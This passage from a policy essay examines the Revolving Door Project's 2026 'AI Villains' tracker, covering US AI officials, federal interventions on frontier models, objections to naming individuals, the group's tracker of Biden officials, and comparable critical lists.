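The four companies' interests overlap most on infrastructure, because all of them gain from more data centers, and this is also where the administration has been most consistently helpful. The Revolving Door Project's claim is strongest on issues where the companies agree and much weaker where they compete.

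### Who ran AI policy after Sacks

Sacks stepped down as AI czar in March 2026, and Sriram Krishnan left in June. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* describes the officials who took over their work that month.

Lutnick became the most visible of them because of his letter to Anthropic. Axios's sources said he had earlier fallen out of favor for going off message in interviews, but a senior official now praised him for "fixing a problem". Amazon contacted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing, with its concerns about Anthropic. Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to banks and persuaded Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, to take the danger seriously. She then helped reopen talks with Anthropic.

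Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, who had worked with Sacks and Krishnan on overriding state laws, still defended Sacks's views. The other officials were divided. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. Cairncross's head of policy was also about to leave, which would further reduce the White House's technical expertise.

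None of these officials is among the twelve people on the Revolving Door Project's list, though they were making the most important federal decisions about AI that summer. Calcagno's launch newsletter, published on 9 July, mentions neither the order that took Fable offline four weeks earlier nor the green light GPT-5.6 received the day before.

Sacks's post had a role throughout the December 2025 order against state AI laws, but the June order gives the leading roles to the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency. Kratsios is only one of the people they must consult. A tech industry source told Axios it was unclear what expertise the Treasury had in finding software flaws. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest that the department's role may reflect Bessent's influence after Mythos rather than any special competence.

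By November CAISI had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It belongs to the Commerce Department, but its staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office at the administration's request, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. This raises a concern about the center's independence. If the people running the tests answer to the president's staff, it is harder for companies and the public to know whether a model failed a test or its developer displeased the president.

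### Trump's statements and the "Super Intelligence Force"

Trump's statements about AI in the fall of 2026 were inconsistent. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). The next day Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, pointed out that Trump was denouncing AI regulation while his government ran a secret review of new models.

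Less than three weeks later, on 4 October, Trump announced a federal task force on AI called the "Super Intelligence Force". He had met the leaders of the largest AI companies the week before, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission will lead it with Clayton. Trump said the group would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). That is a much wider range of people than the executives and investors who dominate PCAST, though Trump's promise does not guarantee that the group will consult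 them.

In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but said "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

These remarks are less contradictory than they sound, because Trump seems to object to general rules that bind the government as well as the companies, but not to stepping in when he sees a problem. His officials handled Fable and GPT-5.6 this way. In June, Axios described the result as a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in particular companies without clear rules. Trump agreed with companies that had spent years arguing against regulation, but he still intervened in their business.

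### Capture, favoritism or security

The Revolving Door Project believes that the industry has captured the government. There is good evidence for this on data centers, chip exports and health software. The most vivid example came in May, when a former official who invests in AI telephoned the president, the signing of an order that several agencies had negotiated was cancelled, and the order was shelved for twelve days. But the government also took a leading company's best product off the market and made another company wait for permission to sell its own, which a captured government would not have done.

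A subtler version of the capture argument is that established companies sometimes welcome regulation because it burdens smaller competitors more. Vance accused AI companies of this in Paris. The International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) warns that the voluntary review could favor incumbents, and the private preview of the framework makes that warning somewhat more plausible. But the companies that suffered in June were incumbents, and Altman's comments did not suggest that he had arranged the delay.

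Favoritism toward particular companies explains the Pentagon's conduct better. It punished Anthropic for its contract terms, and OpenAI took the work. The rules also leave plenty of room for favors. Conner points out that officials could secretly choose the Republican National Committee as a "trusted partner" for a new model before an election and leave out the Democrats, though nobody has shown that they did anything like this. But favoritism doesn't explain the summer's events as well, because the government delayed OpenAI's model even though the company's president had given $25 million to Trump's super PAC. The government did treat the two companies differently, making a request to OpenAI and issuing a legal order to Anthropic, but Anthropic had already released its model and OpenAI had not.

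The growing influence of security officials best explains federal policy on frontier models. It explains why the policy changed after Mythos and not after an election or a donation. It also explains why the NSA decides which models count, why the Treasury became involved on behalf of the banks, and why Trump put the head of national intelligence in charge of the new task force. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, criticized the June order as a "significant win for the military-industrial complex". The Revolving Door Project might well agree, since it objects to military AI too.

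However, the security officials' interest is limited to hacking. The June order requires special attention only for models that are unusually good at it. The order does nothing about jobs, power bills, pollution, children or the use of AI to make decisions about people, the subjects that worry most Americans and fill most of the tracker. At the end of 2026, the companies were still getting most of what they wanted from Washington on those subjects.

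## Objections to naming people as villains, and the replies

By mid-2026 David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan had left the White House, yet data center companies were still getting the permits and land they wanted, so it is fair to ask what a list of names is for. The Revolving Door Project gave an answer in the subtitle of its launch newsletter, "AI Isn't Human, But Its Profiteers Are". Congress can question the people who lobbied for a data center at a hearing, but not the data center itself. Critics could still object that the list is dangerous, partisan or arbitrary, or that it distracts from the real causes of the policy.

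### The risk of violence

In April 2026 a 20-year-old man traveled from Texas to San Francisco and allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*, reports that authorities then found a manifesto that warned AI would drive humanity extinct and included a threat of murder. Not long before, someone had shot at the house of an Indiana city councilman who supported a data center in his district. The councilman said the attacker fired 13 bullets and left a "no data centers" sign at the door. Some social media users cheered the attack on Altman, and one wrote that he was "not scared enough".

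A list of "villains" could be dangerous with an angry audience. It gives them specific names, and calling someone a villain condemns their character rather than a decision they made.

Nothing links the tracker to violence, however. The Revolving Door Project published it three months after the two attacks, and it has no known connection to any attack since. The motives also don't closely match the group's arguments. The man accused of attacking Altman feared human extinction, while the group mostly writes about money, jobs and pollution. The Indiana shooting is closer to the group's concerns, but an attacker could find a local councilman without a national list.

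Chris Lehane responded to the attack on Altman by warning that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. He was talking about predictions rather than lists of executives, and he criticized both "doomers" and people who promise that everyone will soon be painting watercolors in a beach house. As Angelo points out, some of the most frightening predictions have come from the industry. Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, expected it to automate most white-collar tasks within 18 months. Lehane has an interest in a calmer debate, since alarm makes strict regulation more likely, but he could still be right about the danger.

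The best reply to the safety objection is that powerful people would escape most scrutiny if the risk of an attack were enough reason not to name them. The profiles cover jobs, investments, donations and lobbying, which newspapers report on all the time. The Revolving Door Project's profile of Jensen Huang gives his net worth but not where he lives.

This reply is a better defense of the facts in the profiles than of the title. Jacob Helberg's investments would be just as relevant on a page called "AI and the revolving door". The word "villain" is hardest to justify for people who aren't well known. On 31 August the Revolving Door Project published a profile of Molly Solsbury, who directs the Pentagon's program for the Maven Smart System, a military AI platform. Unlike Huang and Musk, a program director probably can't afford bodyguards and publicists, and she has far less say over national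 policy than they do.

Accuracy also matters more when a list calls people villains. In its launch newsletter, the Revolving Door Project makes the serious accusation that Larry Ellison "organized the effort to challenge the 2020 presidential results", but the public evidence shows only that he joined a call about it.

The opposite danger is that officials will treat criticism of the industry as a sign of extremism. The federal government has the label "anti-tech violent extremism" for violence against technology and the people behind it. The civil liberties objection is that a category based on what people oppose can easily include peaceful opponents. The FBI faced this criticism over "Black identity extremists", a category it introduced in 2017, and its director said in 2019 that the bureau had stopped using the term. Most Americans oppose data centers, so investigators would learn almost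 nothing from a person's opposition to them. There is no sign that officials have applied the label to the Revolving Door Project.

### Partisanship and the tracker of Biden officials

The Revolving Door Project's title, "AI Villains and the Trump Administration", mostly ruled out officials from Democratic administrations. On 3 August 2026, the group published a separate tracker of more than 100 senior Biden officials who had gone to work for the AI industry.

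Unlike the first tracker, this second one has a published method. The Revolving Door Project says it searched for former executive branch employees who now work for AI companies or sit on their boards. It judged their seniority by their titles and the scope of their work, and checked their careers against professional biographies and government records. It includes companies whose business depends heavily on AI, but not those that merely use AI products. The group asks readers to report errors.

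The Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) counts 22 former Biden officials at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic, nine at Meta and three at Palantir, of whom it names only two. Katrina Mulligan went from a senior Defense Department post to running OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government. Morgan Dwyer and Benjamin Schwartz joined OpenAI from the Commerce Department office that handed out subsidies for chip factories. The group wants a future Democratic administration to keep such people out of senior jobs, especially in AI policy and procurement.

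The numbers have limits. A president makes about 4,000 political appointments, so 100 people are a small share of an administration's senior staff. The Revolving Door Project doesn't compare AI with banking or any other industry, and it defines the AI industry broadly, including consulting firms with AI clients and investment firms that prominently back AI startups. The group acknowledges that the Trump administration may have pushed out some career officials who wanted to stay, but replies that they could have found work outside AI.

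A later job is also weak evidence of what someone did in government. Tarun Chhabra worked on chip export limits at Biden's National Security Council and then joined Anthropic, which wants tighter limits. He may have chosen an employer that agreed with him.

The Biden tracker is good evidence against the claim that the Revolving Door Project excuses Democrats. The group also wrote to Hakeem Jeffries about the House Democrats' AI commission and criticized Cheri Bustos, a former Democratic congresswoman who lobbies for OpenAI, for starting a political nonprofit. It called on OpenAI to cut ties with Larry Summers, who served in two Democratic administrations, over his connections to Jeffrey Epstein.

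The group nevertheless openly wants Democrats to win. The Revolving Door Project summarized an August op-ed by its director, Jeff Hauser, and Dylan Gyauch-Lewis as an argument that Democrats "can build an enduring political majority" if they refuse to bail out AI companies. In September, worried that the party would lose votes, it complained that a new job at OpenAI for the daughter of Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' Senate leader, was undermining their message against corruption.

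So the group behaves like a faction within Democratic politics that wants its side to win and to change. Its politics don't make Helberg's disclosures or OpenAI's lobbying reports any less accurate, but they help explain why it calls Trump's allies "villains" while listing Biden's former officials under the dry title *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials*. Lehane, a lifelong Democrat, is an exception, but he made the list for what he has done during Trump's presidency.

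### Who is on the list and who isn't

The Revolving Door Project's list has at least 19 names. In addition to the twelve from Sacks to Sergey Brin, the group published at least seven more profiles between late July and the end of August.

| Person | Position | Added (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Shyam Sankar | Chief technology officer, Palantir | 28 July |
| Jensen Huang | Chief executive, Nvidia | 31 July |
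| Eric Schmidt | Former chief executive, Google | 17 August |
| Cameron Stanley | Chief digital and AI officer, Defense Department | 25 August |
| Andrew Mapes | Stanley's principal deputy | 25 August |
| Sriram Krishnan | Former senior White House adviser on AI | 31 August |
| Molly Solsbury | Director of the Maven program, Defense Department | 31 August |

These additions answer some possible complaints about the original eight. Huang probably influenced chip policy more than anyone else in business, so a list without him would have been hard to take seriously. With Stanley, Mapes and Solsbury, the group has now profiled five serving federal officials, which fits its purpose better than adding another investor would. Krishnan had appeared in Marc Andreessen's profile and now has his own. In it, Clarke traces his career through Microsoft, Facebook, Snapchat, Yahoo and Twitter to Andreessen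 Horowitz.

Some very influential people are not among the 19. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter that took Anthropic's Fable offline in June, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped change the White House's mind about dangerous models. Emil Michael's omission is stranger, because the group profiled Stanley and Mapes, who run an office that has reported to him since 2025. Michael is now also a vice chair of Trump's Super Intelligence Force, along with Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor of the government's personnel office, according to *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (Yildirim, 2026). Ferguson, Kupor and the task force's chair, Jay Clayton, are not among the 19 either. But Trump announced the task force appointments on 4 October, almost a month after the group added Brin, and the group may have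 profiled some of these people since.

The business figures missing from the list include Amodei, Microsoft's Satya Nadella, and Ben Horowitz, who gave Leading the Future as much as Andreessen did. Mark Zuckerberg is missing too, but the Revolving Door Project covers him in its series on "oligarchs", which notes that Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over his suspension from its platforms. Musk, Ellison and Andreessen appear in both series, so inclusion in one evidently doesn't rule out inclusion in the other.

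The omissions matter because readers will take the list as a guide to who has power. Someone who relied on it would overestimate OpenAI's role, since four of the 19 people listed work there, and would miss several of the officials who made the most important decisions in the summer of 2026. A one-sided list can also help the competitors of the people on it. No Anthropic executives are listed, although the Revolving Door Project found that the company spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, more than OpenAI did. In the same newsletter, the project wrote that Anthropic is "anything but" the ethical alternative to its competitors that it claims to be, so favoritism doesn't explain the omission.

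The group could reply that any list starts out incomplete. It promised updates at the launch and added at least eleven people within two months. If Lutnick belongs on the list, the group should add him, but his absence doesn't make the charges against Kratsios or anyone else less true. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the list is incomplete, but not to the complaint that it's arbitrary. The group could address that by writing down rules for this list, as it did for its Biden tracker.

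### Causes larger than any person

The strongest objection is that American AI policy would look much the same with different people in charge. Any president would feel pressure to keep up with China. Investors reward companies that build data centers quickly, and a chief executive who refused to do so might lose the job. Two court decisions in 2010, *Citizens United* and *SpeechNow*, together allowed unlimited donations to super PACs.

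Recent events support this view. Leading the Future kept campaigning after Greg Brockman stopped giving to it, and Biden offered federal land for AI data centers before Trump did.

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued more generally in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) that when many people cause harm by following accepted rules, blaming a few of them tends to excuse everyone else. In this case, those excused would include members of Congress who haven't passed a national AI law and shareholders who profit from the AI boom.

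Because each profile is about one person, it can make a policy with many causes look like that person's work. The Revolving Door Project says that Huang urged Congress on 3 December 2025 to oppose state regulation of AI, and that Trump signed his order against state AI laws "later that week". But Trump signed it eight days later, after months of lobbying by other companies. The group also connects the order with Sacks, Altman and Andreessen in their profiles. They may all have contributed, but a reader who saw only one of the profiles would probably overestimate that person's role.

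Some of the best material in Huang's profile describes practices that would continue if he retired tomorrow. The Revolving Door Project describes how Nvidia invests in OpenAI, which then spends money on Nvidia's chips, so that demand looks stronger than it is. The group writes that Nvidia "invested $100 billion", but this was a plan to invest up to that amount in stages. The profile also quotes TechNet, a trade association that Nvidia belongs to, boasting that it worked on 808 state and local bills in 2025 and that its position prevailed 87% of the time. That figure is TechNet's own, and may include many bills that were never likely to pass.

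A good reply is that structural forces don't fully explain particular decisions. Rivalry with China can't by itself explain why the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. The rivalry was the same in both months, so someone had to make a choice. Nor can the structure of campaign finance by itself explain the twelve-day delay to the order on frontier models, which Sacks caused with a telephone call in May 2026.

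Dennis Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), called the difficulty of assigning blame in government "the problem of many hands". He argued that officials remain responsible if they helped to cause an outcome and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion, even if many others helped too. By that standard, Kratsios and Dean Ball are clearly responsible for the AI Action Plan. But a person can be responsible for a policy without being a villain, especially if they believed, with reason, that it was good for the country. Ball's disputes with the Pentagon make him the hardest of the 19 to call a villain.

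The Revolving Door Project has also addressed structural problems in its *AI First* report, which lists 27 policies and hardly depends on personalities. Names are useful for other purposes, such as judging who should stay out of a decision, whom Congress should question and whom the next president shouldn't hire. An organization that studies appointments would care about these questions.

### Whether shaming works

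Research on whether "naming and shaming" changes behavior has had mixed results. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson found a large effect from press releases that the US workplace safety agency began issuing in 2009 about employers whose fines exceeded a set amount. Johnson compared cases just above and just below that amount. After a press release, nearby workplaces in the same industry committed far fewer violations, an improvement that would otherwise have required about 210 extra inspections.

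Those employers knew what to avoid, because inspectors had found specific violations and the agency publicized fines above a known threshold. An executive who wanted to stay off the "villains" list would have no such guidance, and one already on it would not know how to get off, since the group states no conditions for removing a profile.

Results for governments are less encouraging. In *Sticks and Stones* (2008), Emilie Hafner-Burton studied 145 countries from 1975 to 2000 and found that international criticism of human rights abuses was seldom followed by an end to political violence. Some governments improved in one area while getting worse in another. In *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023), Rochelle Terman argues that criticism from a friend has more effect than criticism from a rival, which can make defiance popular at home.

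Terman's argument is about countries, not companies, but it fits what has happened so far. An attack from a progressive group is unlikely to worry Andreessen much or lose him many friends in Trump's White House. Brockman stopped donating after his own employees objected, a month before the list of villains existed. If Terman is right, the Revolving Door Project's Biden tracker could have more effect than its list of villains, because Democrats who hope for jobs in the next administration have a reason to care about the group's opinion.

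### Similar lists

Among other critics of the industry, the nearest equivalent to the project's list is *Who's behind it*, a page with a link labeled "Villains" from Guardrails Alliance, the super PAC that opposes Leading the Future. The alliance presents Andreessen, the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and Brockman as numbered "subjects", with a list of "charges" against each. Some of the alliance's money comes from OpenAI employees, who may therefore be helping to pay for an attack on Brockman, their company's president.

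The alliance's page is much less reliable than the Revolving Door Project's. It is on a hosting company's default address, so it may be an unfinished draft. The alliance calls Brockman OpenAI's "former president", though he still holds the post. It accuses him of leading the company's campaign against California's SB 1047, although he was on leave when OpenAI announced its opposition in August 2024. It also quotes Senate testimony by Brockman from 2023, but Altman testified for OpenAI that year. It correctly reports the $25 million from the Brockmans.

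Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, concentrates on policies and uses names as examples. It lists the appointment to PCAST of nine technology billionaires worth a combined $900 billion, alongside complaints about deregulation and the use of trade policy to weaken other countries' rules. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) also tracks dealings between companies and the White House. It uses harsh language, calling part of the industry "extractive and manipulative", but readers can check whether a particular favor took place.

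The Plot Against America, an anonymous website, has 23 profiles and claims that a network of billionaires "is openly calling for the end of democracy". It gives numbered sources for its quotations, but it also lists Peter Thiel's friendships, including one with Altman, under "Influence".

| Publisher | Target | Evidence | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revolving Door Project, "AI villains" | Executives, investors and officials | Filings and press reports | Hostile title, mostly dry entries |
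| Revolving Door Project, Biden officials | People who moved to AI companies | Biographies and government records | Critical but restrained |
| Guardrails Alliance | Three people it links to a rival super PAC | Few sources, several errors | A mock criminal file |
| Public Citizen | Federal policies and appointments | Government documents and press reports | Critical |
| Consumer Federation of America | Dealings between companies and the White House | Public events and policy decisions | Scornful |
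| The Plot Against America | A network of billionaires and allies | Quotations with numbered sources | Alarmed |

The Revolving Door Project's profiles are better documented than their title suggests. Its Biden tracker shows that it can make a pointed argument about named people without labeling them.

### Responses from the people named

None of the 19 is known to have replied to the tracker, and Common Dreams included no response from them in its story about the launch. A public reply would mostly have brought the list more readers, so their silence isn't an admission.

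Several of the people named have answered the underlying charges elsewhere. Altman denied wanting government guarantees for data centers, Sacks's spokesperson said he stayed within his 130-day limit, and Helberg certified that he had kept his ethics agreement. The Revolving Door Project includes a few such statements in its profiles, but not always on the points that matter most. In Huang's profile, it quotes him telling shareholders that he sees "something very different" from a bubble, but it gives no response from him about the $1 million it says he paid to have dinner with Trump.
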